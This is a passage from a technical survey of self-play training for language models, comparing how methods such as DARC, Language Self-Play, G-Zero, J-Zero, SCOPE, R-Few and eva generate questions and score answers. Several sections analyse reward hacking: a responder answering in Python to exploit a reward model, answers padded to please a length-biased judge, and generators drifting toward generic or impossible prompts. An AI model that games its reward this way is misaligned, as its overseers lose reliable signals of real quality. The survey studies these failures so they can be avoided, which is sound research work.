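4. **Reward accuracy.** If $D$ is the measured pass rate and $\tau$ the target, the generator earns $1-|D-\tau|$.

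A question with a target of 50% and a measured pass rate of 40% earns a reward of 0.9, no matter how much any responder improves later. The generator trains on 20,000 documents, half from a mathematical collection and half from general web text.

DARC then freezes the generator, which writes the full set of questions, and trains the responder on them from easy to hard. To label the questions, the responder first answers each one with access to the document. Its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and DARC discards questions on which too few answers agree. The same model then learns to reach that answer without the document, so the labels draw on information it lacks during training.

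Over nine mathematics and general-reasoning benchmarks, DARC raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 41.9 to 52.2, Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.9 to 56.3, and an 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker model from 24.6 to 40.6. R-Zero reached 48.2, 53.7 and 35.2, but it had no documents. SPICE is a closer comparison because it trains both roles in a loop and also uses documents. When Fan and colleagues reran SPICE with DARC's documents and prompts, it reached 50.2, 53.9 and 38.4, which is 2.0 to 2.4 points below DARC.

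The documents alone account for much of DARC's gain in the smaller model. When Fan and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model only to predict the documents' text, its mathematics average rose from 53.1 to 62.9, which is 72% of DARC's improvement. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share was 28%.

They also changed one part of DARC at a time, using the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
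|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.1 | 27.9 |
| Full method | 66.7 | 34.1 |
| Majority-vote labels without the document | 65.0 | 33.6 |
| Off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B as generator | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| Easy questions only | 65.3 | 32.7 |

Each change lowered the score by less than two points. None of these versions puts the generator back into a loop with the responder, so the table can't show how much separating the two contributed. It does show that a generator with no training for this task was enough for 12.4 of the 13.6 points gained in mathematics.

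Removing the document from the labelling step did little harm, which is consistent with another test. Fan and colleagues looked at cases where having the document changed the result, and Qwen3-4B-Base did better with the document in only 50.9% of them. With documents longer than about 5,000 tokens, the figure fell to 39.2%, perhaps because irrelevant text distracted the model.

Closely matching the generator to the responder may matter less than the design of co-evolving methods implies, at least for one pass through a fixed set of questions. Fan and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on questions from the generator built on the 4-billion-parameter model. It reached 70.9 in mathematics, almost the same as the 71.1 it reached with questions from its own generator. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained less from the 4-billion-parameter generator's questions, rising from 49.6 to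 51.4.

DARC's validation score rose steadily during that pass. This is encouraging, but R-Zero's decline appeared over repeated rounds, and DARC has no second round in which the generator could drift. It also cannot replace its hard questions once the responder has mastered them.

### Restricting the vocabulary

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) keep the loop running but restrict what the generator can write. They compare this to the rules of a game such as Go, which force players to find strong positions using a limited set of moves. Natural language has no such rules, so a generator can settle on any template that earns reward.

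A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Vocabulary dropout changes this process in four steps:

1. **Draw a mask.** Before each batch, the method keeps each token with probability $\alpha$, set to 0.75 or 0.85, and removes the others. It always keeps the tokens needed to mark the question and the answer.
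2. **Block the removed tokens.** Their scores become minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.
3. **Write and update.** The generator writes with the remaining tokens. GRPO then updates it using probabilities over the full vocabulary.
4. **Draw again.** The next batch gets a new mask. Masking continues when the trained generator writes questions for the responder, but the responder itself always has its full vocabulary.

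A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty on a phrase, but it can't bring back a blocked token. If a mask keeps each unprotected token with probability $\alpha=0.75$, a template that needs ten particular unprotected tokens is available only $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, of the time. Because the mask keeps changing, the generator also can't switch permanently to one substitute.

Dineen and colleagues tested this in R-Zero over five rounds. They made one change to the loop, rewarding the responder for matching the generator's answer instead of the majority answer.

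Without dropout, the generator stagnated almost at once. Between the first and second rounds, the responder's average score on the generator's questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Both second-round averages were above the filter's upper limit of 0.7, so many questions were too easy to use.

Two other measures, the Vendi score and epiplexity, also stopped changing much after the second round. The Vendi score uses embeddings to estimate how many distinct questions a set contains. Epiplexity estimates how much a model could learn from the set. To calculate it, a fresh model is trained on the questions, and its loss when it first sees them is compared with its loss after training. A large drop means the questions contain patterns to learn.

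Self-BLEU, which measures word overlap among the generated questions, stayed flat for all five rounds despite this change. The share of questions whose embeddings were far from those of earlier rounds was also flat, so comparing meaning instead of words can also fail to reveal it. Self-BLEU was about half as high with dropout, so it could distinguish the two methods even though it didn't show the start of the stagnation.

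The effect on the responder depended on model size. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, from three runs per version:

| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| No dropout | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| Keep 85% of tokens | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Keep 75% of tokens | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| Keep 75%, only while the generator trains | 37.4 | 41.8 |
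| Keep 75%, only while it writes the responder's questions | 37.8 | 42.2 |

Dineen and colleagues argue that a larger model has more ways to work around missing tokens. But small tests count heavily in the averages. About five sixths of the 4.4-point gain at 8 billion parameters came from three competition tests with 100 questions in total, while the score on 500 other competition problems fell by 1.8 points. The 4.6-point gain on OlympiadBench, which has 910 problems, is stronger evidence. At 4 billion parameters, the 1-point gain with the milder mask depended entirely on one test with 40 questions.

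The number of training questions with correct answers may also explain why the stronger mask helped the responder at 8 billion parameters but hurt it at 4 billion. In the last round at 8 billion, 510 questions passed the difficulty filter without dropout and 1,408 passed with the stronger mask. The number whose generated answers were confirmed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini doubled, from 163 to 325. At 4 billion, more questions also passed with the mask (1,222 against 946), but the number with confirmed answers hardly changed (269 against 275).

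To test the questions apart from their faulty labels, Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs and kept only those whose answers another model confirmed. They trained one new 4-billion-parameter model on the questions written under dropout and another on those written without it. The first averaged 41.3 and the second 38.2. The dropout questions seem to have been better training material, but if that set was larger, its model also received more training, because each model went through its set three times.

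Dropout didn't stop the questions from becoming less reliable. Over five rounds at 8 billion parameters, the share of the generator's answers that GPT-4.1 mini confirmed fell from 81.4% to 38.0% without dropout and from 61.8% to 32.4% with it. Some mistakes were basic. In one question, John starts with 50 dollars and spends 10 on ice cream, and the generator's answer is that he has 50 left.

The benefit also depended on which models were paired. When an 8-billion-parameter generator wrote for a 4-billion-parameter responder, dropout lowered the average from 38.8 to 37.4. Self-play did not consistently improve a small model that had already learned to follow instructions, with or without dropout. In another test at 8 billion parameters, Dineen and colleagues gradually relaxed the mask from 75% to 100% of the vocabulary. The responder peaked in round three instead of round five, which fits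 the finding that stagnation starts early.

### One model or two

Freezing or restricting only the generator is simplest when each role has its own weights. Using one model for both roles takes less memory, and *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) argues that training in each role also improves the other. Its generator writes an optimisation problem in words, along with a mathematical model and working code, and the responder has to reconstruct the model and code from the words alone. Practice at writing valid models should help with solving, and vice versa. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) also uses one model, which acts as the generator when given a special prompt.

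Separate models did better than a shared one in two direct comparisons. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, the responder averaged 38.27 in mathematics with separate models and 35.10 with one shared model, even though the shared model had started about two points ahead. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) train models to call software tools, such as a calendar or a weather service. Their generator invents a request, a list of available tools and the correct call. Sharing weights lowered the score by 17.42 points, while freezing the generator lowered it by 6.19. They attribute the harm from sharing to a conflict between the two roles' goals.

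In both studies, sharing weights hurt performance more than freezing a separate generator. The difference was small in the mathematics experiment, where the responder averaged 36.05 with a frozen generator. Using two models may help partly because it adds capacity, since each role has its own full set of weights.

Dineen and colleagues also tested whether learning to write questions makes a model better at answering them. After five rounds without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter generator scored 38.8 on the mathematics benchmarks, against 38.9 for the base model. The 4-billion-parameter generator improved from 30.1 to 32.8. But R-Zero's reward doesn't depend on whether the generator's own answer is right, so a method that requires working code could improve answering more.

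### Adapting and staying sound

Training the generator made its questions less sound in some systems and sounder in others. In the R-Zero runs of Dineen and colleagues, the share of correct answers fell by more than half. In one of PasoDoble's runs, that share rose from 50% to 59% over 200 steps, and OpenSIR's questions were valid much more often after training. These figures come from different judges, but the directions of change are consistent with each system's reward. R-Zero's reward is highest when the responder's answers split evenly, which can happen when a question is flawed. OpenSIR gives no credit for solvability unless at least half the answers agree, and PasoDoble gives no reward when the responder rarely reaches the generator's answer.

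Freezing therefore keeps a bad reward from degrading a good generator, but it also stops a poor generator from improving when the reward is good. Its value depends on how sound the first prompts are and how long they remain useful. PasoDoble's generator could draw on a mathematics corpus, and freezing it lowered performance by only a few points. OpenSIR's generator initially wrote mostly invalid questions, and freezing it eliminated almost all of the performance gain.

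DARC trains the generator against a fixed standard and then stops training it, which resembles Wei and colleagues' advice to keep self-play short and well grounded. The difficulty settings then gradually go out of date. A possible compromise is to repeat DARC's two stages, updating the model that measures difficulty only between passes and checking the new questions each time. That would bring back a slower form of co-evolution, and Fan and colleagues did not test whether it would stay stable. They designed DARC mainly for questions with verifiable answers, so a version for open-ended requests would need another way to measure difficulty.

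## What happens when a reward model, not a checker, scores the responses?

For open-ended requests, the usual measure of difficulty is the score a reward model gives the responder's answers. A sound checker is right about every prompt the generator can write, but a reward model is least reliable on prompts unlike those it was trained on. A co-evolving generator keeps producing new prompts.

The reward model may be wrong about a prompt. Suppose it gives higher scores to long answers, and the generator writes "Apologise to a customer in one short sentence." Rambling answers then score higher than good ones. The reward model may instead be noisy, giving different scores to equally good answers. Or the responder may find a way of writing that earns a high score on almost any prompt. It can learn this without a generator, from a fixed set of human prompts.

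In a zero-sum game, the generator gains from prompts on which the reward model underrates good answers, while the responder gains from answers that the reward model overrates. A trick that raises the responder's scores therefore lowers the generator's reward, and the generator isn't necessarily the cause when training collapses.

Comparing scores between prompts adds another problem. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. If $J(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the model's predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

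$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(J(x,y_1)-J(x,y_2))}}$$

Adding 5 to every score for one prompt doesn't change this probability. Training therefore teaches the reward model how answers to one prompt compare, but doesn't directly constrain how average scores compare across prompts. Such a shift doesn't affect the responder's update, because GRPO subtracts each prompt's average score. But a generator rewarded for prompts with low average scores depends on the comparison across prompts.

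### When noise looks like room for improvement

eva, which weights each prompt by the gap between the best and worst of six scores, avoids this problem because the gap doesn't depend on the average. But noise also widens the gap. What follows is a derivation, not an experimental result.

Suppose the responder writes six equally good answers, and their scores vary independently around the same value with standard deviation $\sigma$. The true gap in quality is zero. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected gap in scores is

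$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}-\text{worst}] \approx 2.53\,\sigma$$

The exact shape of the noise matters little, since uniformly distributed noise gives $2.47\sigma$. Using the best score minus the mean halves the original figure to about $1.27\sigma$, but the result is still proportional to the noise.

Usually the answers also differ in quality. If their true quality has a standard deviation of $\tau$, the expected gap becomes $2.53\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ under the same assumptions. Only a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of it reflects a real difference between the two answers:

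| Prompt | Spread in quality, $\tau$ | Noise, $\sigma$ | Expected gap in scores | Expected gap in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable scores | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Erratic scores | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Equally good answers, erratic scores | 0 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0 |

A method that draws prompts in proportion to the gap would pick the erratic prompt twice as often as the reliable one, although the erratic prompt's best-scored answer is better by only half as much. On the prompt with equally good answers, choosing a "better" one is arbitrary, as in the coin-flip task. If the responder trains with GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation makes the updates from such a prompt as large as those from any other.

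The noise in a reward model's scores comes from differences between answers that shouldn't matter, such as a change of wording. Scoring the same answers again wouldn't reduce it, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. If a difference like the use of bullet points raises scores on many prompts, the responder can learn to exploit it.

Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as an oracle, which sets $\sigma$ to zero in their theory. A direct test would be to have people compare the best- and worst-scored answers to prompts the method selects often and to prompts it selects rarely. If selection favours noise, people should agree with the reward model less often on the frequently selected prompts.

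### Language Self-Play

The method in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, from Meta, uses a reward model as the judge for both roles. With $R(q,a)$ as the reward model's score for answer $a$ to prompt $q$, the two roles play a minimax game:

$$\min_{\text{generator}}\;\max_{\text{responder}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(q,a)\big]$$

At each step, the model writes a batch of prompts as the generator and several answers to each as the responder. Let $V(q)$ be the average score of the answers to prompt $q$. An answer's advantage is its score minus $V(q)$. The generator's reward is $-V(q)$, so a prompt's advantage is the batch average of $V$ minus $V(q)$. If three prompts have average scores of 2, 5 and 8, the prompts' advantages are +3, 0 and −3. The method adds the losses for the two roles and updates the shared weights once.

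Like other zero-sum rewards, this one favours impossible requests. A string of random characters might do equally well, because no answer to it is any good. To discourage such strings, both roles pay a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. For a prompt $q$, the penalty is

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q)}$$

where $\pi(q)$ is the probability that the generator now writes the prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(q)$ is the probability before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Making a prompt 150 times as likely as it was costs about $5\beta$. A random string starts with such a tiny probability that making it common would be very expensive.

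But the penalty measures only how likely a prompt was before training, and an impossible request in ordinary English may have been fairly likely. The three sample prompts in the paper seem to move toward such requests. The prompt after 500 iterations was a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to projects. The prompt after 1,000 was a request for steps to build a submarine that can dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank, and the one after 1,500 was a request for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters.

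Three samples are too few to establish a trend, and impossible requests can be useful practice if the judge rewards honest answers. The response included a warning that the submarine might be impossible, but it still gave a design. It also put the pressure at 100 metres at about 1,000 times the surface pressure, when the correct figure is about 11 times. A reward model may miss that error, which a checker could catch.

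### "Adversarial nonsense" and a second judge

In some of the Meta experiments, self-play eventually degenerated into what the paper calls "adversarial nonsense". In the paper's only concrete example, the responder exploited a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant by learning to answer most queries in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful. The paper includes no nonsensical prompts from the generator and doesn't report how often training failed in this way.

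The same reward model was also unreliable when no generator was choosing the prompts. For every method tried, including ordinary GRPO on an existing set of instructions, higher rewards from it didn't lead to better scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. The final experiments used a different reward model, from the Skywork family, which proved more reliable.

The remedy for the nonsense was a second judge. The original model reads each prompt and answer and gives a quality score from 0 to 7, with one point for each criterion met. Two criteria concern the prompt: the task must be identifiable, and the instruction must be clear, specific and well structured. The other five concern the answer, including whether it is understandable, useful and well written. The responder's reward gains this score, and the generator's reward gains its average, $V_Q(q)$:

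$$r_{\text{generator}}(q) = V_Q(q) - V(q)$$

The game is then no longer zero-sum, because both roles benefit from clear prompts and good answers. But the formula also rewards disagreement between the judges. The generator's reward is highest when the original model scores the answers high and the reward model scores them low, which could happen because either score is wrong. An impossible request can still be clear, specific and well structured, so it can earn both points for the prompt.

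According to the paper, training could continue effectively indefinitely with the quality score. The benchmark results give some support for it. These are win rates on AlpacaEval against the original model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GPT-4o choosing between the answers:

| Training | From the original model | After GRPO on existing data |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on existing data | 40.9% | – |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
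| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

These win rates are better than they look, because ties count separately. The original model wins, ties and loses against itself about a third of the time each, so the baseline is 33%, not 50%. But a higher win rate alone doesn't prove that the model improved. Two copies of one model tie often because they write similar answers. If training makes the answers differ more, ties become rarer, and wins and losses can both rise. A model with 40% wins, 40% losses and 20% ties would be no better than the original. The paper doesn't report the loss rates needed to rule this out.

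With about 800 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the three results in the first column are indistinguishable. The quality score made a bigger difference when self-play followed GRPO. Much of that gain came from Vicuna, a set of 80 conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Self-play lowered performance on Koala, which contains the kind of queries people send to chatbots. According to the paper, this is likely because the generator tends to write structured prompts. That may be a side effect of the quality score, which explicitly rewards structure.

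### Three designs from 2026

Later methods change the source of the reward. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) uses no judge, which prevents models from exploiting one. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) keeps the reward model but trains it along with the other two roles. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema et al., 2026), a language model marks each answer against criteria drawn from a document.

| Method | Judge | What earns the generator most | Limits on the generator |
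|---|---|---|---|
| G-Zero | None | Hints that strongly affect the responder's answer | Length and repetition penalties |
| J-Zero | A reward model that keeps training | Low average scores | Repetition penalty and format check |
| SCOPE | A frozen copy of the original model | Average scores near one half | Checks that the task is specific and relates to the document |

### G-Zero: rewarding useful hints

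G-Zero's generator writes a request together with a short hint. For a resignation email, the hint might be to open with thanks for specific experiences. The responder first answers without the hint. G-Zero then measures how much less likely the responder would have been to write that answer if it had seen the hint. For an answer $a$ with $T$ tokens, request $q$ and hint $h$, the signal is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big]$$

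where $\pi$ gives the responder's probability for each token after the ones before it. If the average log-probability per token is −0.50 without the hint and −0.58 with it, $\delta$ is 0.08. Huang and colleagues reason that $\delta$ is large only when the request is difficult and the hint supplies something the responder lacks. The responder then trains with DPO to prefer its answer with the hint to its answer without it.

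But $\delta$ measures how much a hint changes the answer, not whether the hint improves it. Suppose the request is in English and the hint is "Answer in French." The original answer becomes very unlikely, so the generator earns a large reward, and DPO treats the French answer as better. A hint that gives away the solution would also earn a high reward without teaching the responder how to find it. The generator's instructions forbid hints that reveal the full answer, but its reward doesn't enforce this.

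The penalties address cruder exploits. A hint longer than 200 characters loses 0.03 for every extra 100 characters, so a 400-character hint loses 0.06, which matters because the average $\delta$ in the first round's training data was around 0.05. The repetition penalty is the same kind as R-Zero's, so it misses repetition in different words. Averaging $\delta$ over the tokens is meant to stop the generator from earning more by prompting long answers. But in a sample of 1,824 pairs, longer answers tended to have a lower $\delta$, with a rank correlation of −0.41, so the generator might earn more by writing requests that lead to short answers.

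Before the responder trains, G-Zero discards the half of the pairs with the highest $\delta$. Huang and colleagues suspect that these pairs are more likely to leak the answer, and also want to avoid pushing the responder too far from its normal behaviour. The filter would remove an occasional "Answer in French", but it keeps half the pairs in every round, however bad the pool is. It also works against the generator's reward, which is highest for the pairs it discards.

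An ablation on Qwen3-8B-Base compared several versions of the filter after one round. The average score across chat, instruction-following and mathematics was 33.95 before training, and rose to 34.96 with the lower half, 34.65 with no filter and 34.04 with the upper half. The upper half gave the best chat score, 9.68 against 9.07 for the lower half, but this gap is small for a benchmark of about 800 questions. The ablation shows that G-Zero doesn't depend heavily on the filter, but it doesn't show whether the generator would exploit $\delta$ without the length and repetition penalties.

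In the second round, the median $\delta$ rose. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had learned to write more complex hints for a stronger responder. But a generator trained to maximise $\delta$ would also raise it by writing disruptive hints. Asking people whether the answers with hints were better would distinguish these explanations. The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't distinguish them, because it assumes that wrong preference labels do little harm after filtering.

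After two rounds, the overall average rose by 1.5 points on the Qwen model and 1.1 on a Llama model. The AlpacaEval score rose from 24.12 to 27.86 on Llama but fell slightly on Qwen, so removing the judge didn't consistently improve open-ended answers.

### J-Zero: training the judge

J-Zero's generator receives a reward of one minus the average score of the responder's answers, minus a repetition penalty. The only other penalty is for badly formatted output. The generator therefore has much the same incentives as the one in Language Self-Play would have without its quality score.

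In a second step, J-Zero selects the prompts whose answers have the largest standard deviation in their scores, and only these reach the responder. This excludes prompts whose answers always score near zero, although the generator still earns a reward for them. But it favours prompts that the reward model scores erratically, because noise increases the standard deviation just as it increases the best-minus-worst gap. Chu and colleagues justify the rule with a proof that higher variance in rewards guarantees more improvement in the reward itself. The proof therefore supports selecting noisy prompts only if the reward measures quality accurately. Chu and colleagues don't test how much of the spread in scores comes from noise.

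The selection also depends on a prompt's average score, which reward-model training constrains only loosely. J-Zero uses a logistic function to convert each raw score to a number between 0 and 1. If one prompt's responses have raw scores of −0.5 and 0.5, the converted scores are 0.38 and 0.62. If another prompt's responses have raw scores of 3 and 4, the converted scores are 0.95 and 0.98. The raw scores differ by 1 in both cases, but the first prompt appears to have about eight times as much spread.

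To keep the judge from falling behind, J-Zero trains it on two kinds of answer pairs:

- **Role pairs.** The responder and the generator both answer the same task, and the responder's answer counts as better because only the responder trains to answer well.
- **Subtask pairs.** The generator splits a task into parts, the responder answers each one, and the generator combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the responder's direct answer.

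No judge assigns these labels, so the reward model can't simply reinforce its own judgments. But role pairs could reinforce an exploit. If the responder has learned to pad its answers because the reward model scores longer answers higher, the padded answers are labeled as better, and training on those labels makes the reward model favor padding even more.

To check the labels, Chu and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to pick the better answer in each pair, excluding ties. In the first round, its choices matched the labels for 87.9% of the role pairs but only 21.1% of the subtask pairs. J-Zero uses equal numbers of both, so only about 54% of the first round's labels were right by this standard. Agreement on subtask pairs passed 50% in round four and later reached about 70% to 80%, while agreement on role pairs fell to about 66%.

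Despite its poor start, the judge seems to have improved. On RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95% over ten rounds. Accuracy rose most, from 85.08% to 89.85%, on pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. This is evidence against the worry about padding, at least on the benchmark's prompts. RM-Bench doesn't show whether the judge became more accurate on the prompts the generator was learning to write.

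The ablations used Qwen3-4B-Base. The open-ended score is an average over three benchmarks, which other language models judged:

| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Full method | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| No role pairs | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| No subtask pairs | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |

The version with a frozen judge did about as well as the full method for three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues argue that the responder had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. Alternatively, one of the roles may have begun to exploit the judge's fixed mistakes, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

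A frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters led to an open-ended score of 19.58, well above the 16.37 from the frozen 8-billion-parameter one. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a judge's ability sets the limit, since a smaller judge should usually set a lower one. Training helped both judges, so there is better evidence that training helps than for this explanation of why. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, however, the full method raised the open-ended score by only 0.35 points. Chu and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its benchmark scores, which inflates all the gains somewhat.

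### SCOPE: tasks from documents

SCOPE gives the judge more information to score with. The generator reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task, such as a long-form question or a plan. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, writes a rubric of criteria taken from the article and checks which of them each answer meets. The responder doesn't see the article and has to find the information with its own searches. The generator gets the highest reward when the responder meets half the criteria on average over eight attempts.

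Before a task can earn this reward, it must pass two checks. It has to refer to things that the responder can identify, and it has to relate to the source article. Kwan and colleagues removed these checks in one experiment with Qwen3-8B. In another, they kept the checks and removed a penalty on long answers. Their averages over eight open-ended benchmarks, with an outside model as the judge, were:

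| Version | Average after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| Full method | 43.1 |
| No checks on the generator's tasks | 37.4 |
| No penalty on long answers | 32.8 |

Without the checks, the generator drifted to generic tasks that ignored the article but still got moderate scores. A likely reason is that any sensible answer can meet a rubric's vague criteria but not the ones that depend on the article. If the article is about a particular bridge and the task is "Describe an important piece of engineering," an answer about a different bridge might meet half the criteria, whatever the responder's ability. The generator then gets its full difficulty reward, but the responder learns little from the task.

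Of the four methods that use a learned judge or an internal signal, SCOPE has the most direct evidence of a generator exploiting its reward on open-ended tasks. But its judge is a language model prompted with a rubric, not a reward model trained on human preferences. The fall in the average is also an indirect measure. The checks filter both the responder's training data and the generator's reward, so removing them could hurt the responder even if the generator learned nothing new. Measuring the share of generic tasks in each round, with the data filter left in place, would isolate the generator's effect.

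In the experiment without the length penalty, the responder exploited the judge's tendency to score longer answers higher, and this did more damage. Its answers grew longer until it cut back on its private reasoning to leave more room for the visible answer, and training collapsed. The penalty doesn't affect answers of up to 1,024 tokens, but it roughly halves the score at 1,536 and reduces it to a twentieth at 2,048. All three versions performed similarly for two rounds and diverged only in the third, so a shorter experiment would have missed both failures.

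Even with its safeguards, SCOPE depends on rubrics that test something specific. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics instead of the usual 8-billion-parameter one, the benchmark average fell by 2.8 points. Changing the grading model's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters moved the average by only 0.7 points. The smaller model's rubrics often left out facts from the article, so any answer on the right topic could satisfy them.

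A generator could also benefit from tasks that reveal too little about the rubric. Kwan and colleagues want the rubric to contain information that the task doesn't reveal, because finding it gives the responder something to learn. But if the task is "Plan a visit to the bridge" and the rubric requires the name of the bridge's engineer, the responder could find the name but has no reason to include it. Such a task passes both checks, so a generator could hold scores near one half by leaving out part of what the judge expects, as R-Zero's generator can by leaving out a condition. SCOPE's responder may learn to pack its answers with facts because some might match the rubric. The length penalty limits this but doesn't prevent it.

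## Does anchoring the generator to human prompts keep it on distribution?

Ye and colleagues warn that eva can write prompts unlike its reward model's training data, and suggest retraining the reward model as the prompts change. The alternative is anchoring, which ties the generator to text that people wrote so that its prompts stay closer to what people ask. There are four common forms:

| Form of anchoring | Example | What it restricts | What it leaves free |
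|---|---|---|---|
| Show the generator human prompts | R-Few | The examples the generator works from | Anything the reward teaches it to write instead |
| Have it edit human prompts | eva | The starting point of each new prompt | Where repeated edits lead |
| Mix human prompts into the responder's training | R-Few, eva | What the responder practises | The generator's own output |
| Give the generator documents | SPICE, DARC, SCOPE | The subject matter, and sometimes the answer | The form of the question |

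Mixing human prompts into the responder's training doesn't directly restrict the generator. The responder can stay good at answering human prompts while the generated prompts drift.

### R-Few

R-Few, Yu and colleagues' method, shows human questions to the generator and also trains the responder on them. The questions come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. One version uses 1% of the collection (about 2,300 examples) and the other uses 5% (about 11,600).

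Each time the generator writes, its prompt includes zero to five randomly chosen examples, with instructions that encourage it to brainstorm freely rather than limit itself to the examples. The base model sometimes failed to follow the required format when its prompt was long, so it first goes through a short stage of supervised training on the format.

The generator's reward is the same as in R-Zero. The paper also describes a term for closeness to the human examples, measured by embedding similarity, but the printed reward formula and algorithm both omit it. Without that term, the examples influence what the generator writes, but it loses no reward by moving away from them. If a template earns a high reward, the generator can learn to write it regardless of which examples it sees.

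R-Few trains the responder on human and generated questions together. It estimates the responder's pass rate on every question and keeps the questions with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7. (The text calls these limits quantiles, which would always keep the middle 40% of questions, but the formula applies them to the pass rates.) Correct answers to human questions get extra weight in the reward. For generated questions, R-Few still uses the majority answer as a pseudo-label.

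This selection also narrows the anchor set of human questions. A question drops out of training once the responder solves it more than 70% of the time, so the remaining human questions are increasingly those that are hard for the responder.

The generator trains for five steps and then the responder for ten, and the cycle repeats ten times. These are the averages over nine mathematics and general-reasoning benchmarks:

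| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the human data, R-Few beat R-Zero on all nine benchmarks at both model sizes. The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction, because more than half of R-Few's 3.0-point lead with the 8-billion-parameter model came from two small benchmarks, AMC (40 questions) and GPQA-Diamond (198 questions).

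Some of the lead may also come from training the responder on the human questions, since 11,600 questions are a substantial training set. A baseline trained with ordinary GRPO on those questions alone would show what the generator adds, but Yu and colleagues don't report one.

Their ablations, on the 8-billion-parameter model, don't settle the matter because every version of R-Few keeps the human data in both places. The R-Zero row is calculated from its individual benchmark scores:

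| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R-Few | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Generator not trained | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No format training | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| No selection by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |
| R-Zero | 67.6 | 36.3 |

Leaving the generator untrained lowered scores the most. The text gives the loss as 1.9 and 1.0 points, but those figures are for the version without format training. In this experiment, the version with an untrained generator scored close to R-Zero, which trains the generator but uses no human data. Two more versions would help separate the effects, one that shows human questions only to the generator and one that gives them only to the responder.

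The drift analysis has a similar gap, since it tracks the length and variety of the generated questions without comparing them with human ones. A generator could keep both measures steady while writing questions that nobody asks. R-Few's instructions could also make its wording more varied even without the human prompts, because they are broader than R-Zero's, which cover only competition mathematics.

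### What happens when eva's human prompts run out

eva's prompts all descend from human ones, because its generator only rewrites existing prompts. Its online version, which updates the prompts during training, starts with 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection that people mostly wrote. The responder trains on eight prompts at a time, in three phases:

1. **Warm-up.** Every batch consists of original prompts. eva takes the four with the highest estimated regret, writes four variations of each and stores them in a buffer, until the buffer holds 3,200.
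2. **Mix-up.** Half of each batch comes from the buffer, where prompts with higher regret are more likely to be drawn, and half from the originals. New variations replace used and old ones in the buffer.
3. **Bootstrap.** Once the originals run out, every prompt comes from the buffer. eva writes two variations of each of the four best prompts in a batch, so eight new prompts replace the eight it has just used.

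No original human prompts remain in the last phase, so it tests whether training stays stable without them. The settings show roughly when it begins. According to Ye and colleagues, the warm-up lasts 400 batches, which uses 3,200 originals. The other 6,800 last for 1,700 batches at four per batch, so the originals run out after about 17,000 training prompts. (At 16 new prompts per batch, the buffer would fill in only 200 batches, which would move this point to about 18,000.)

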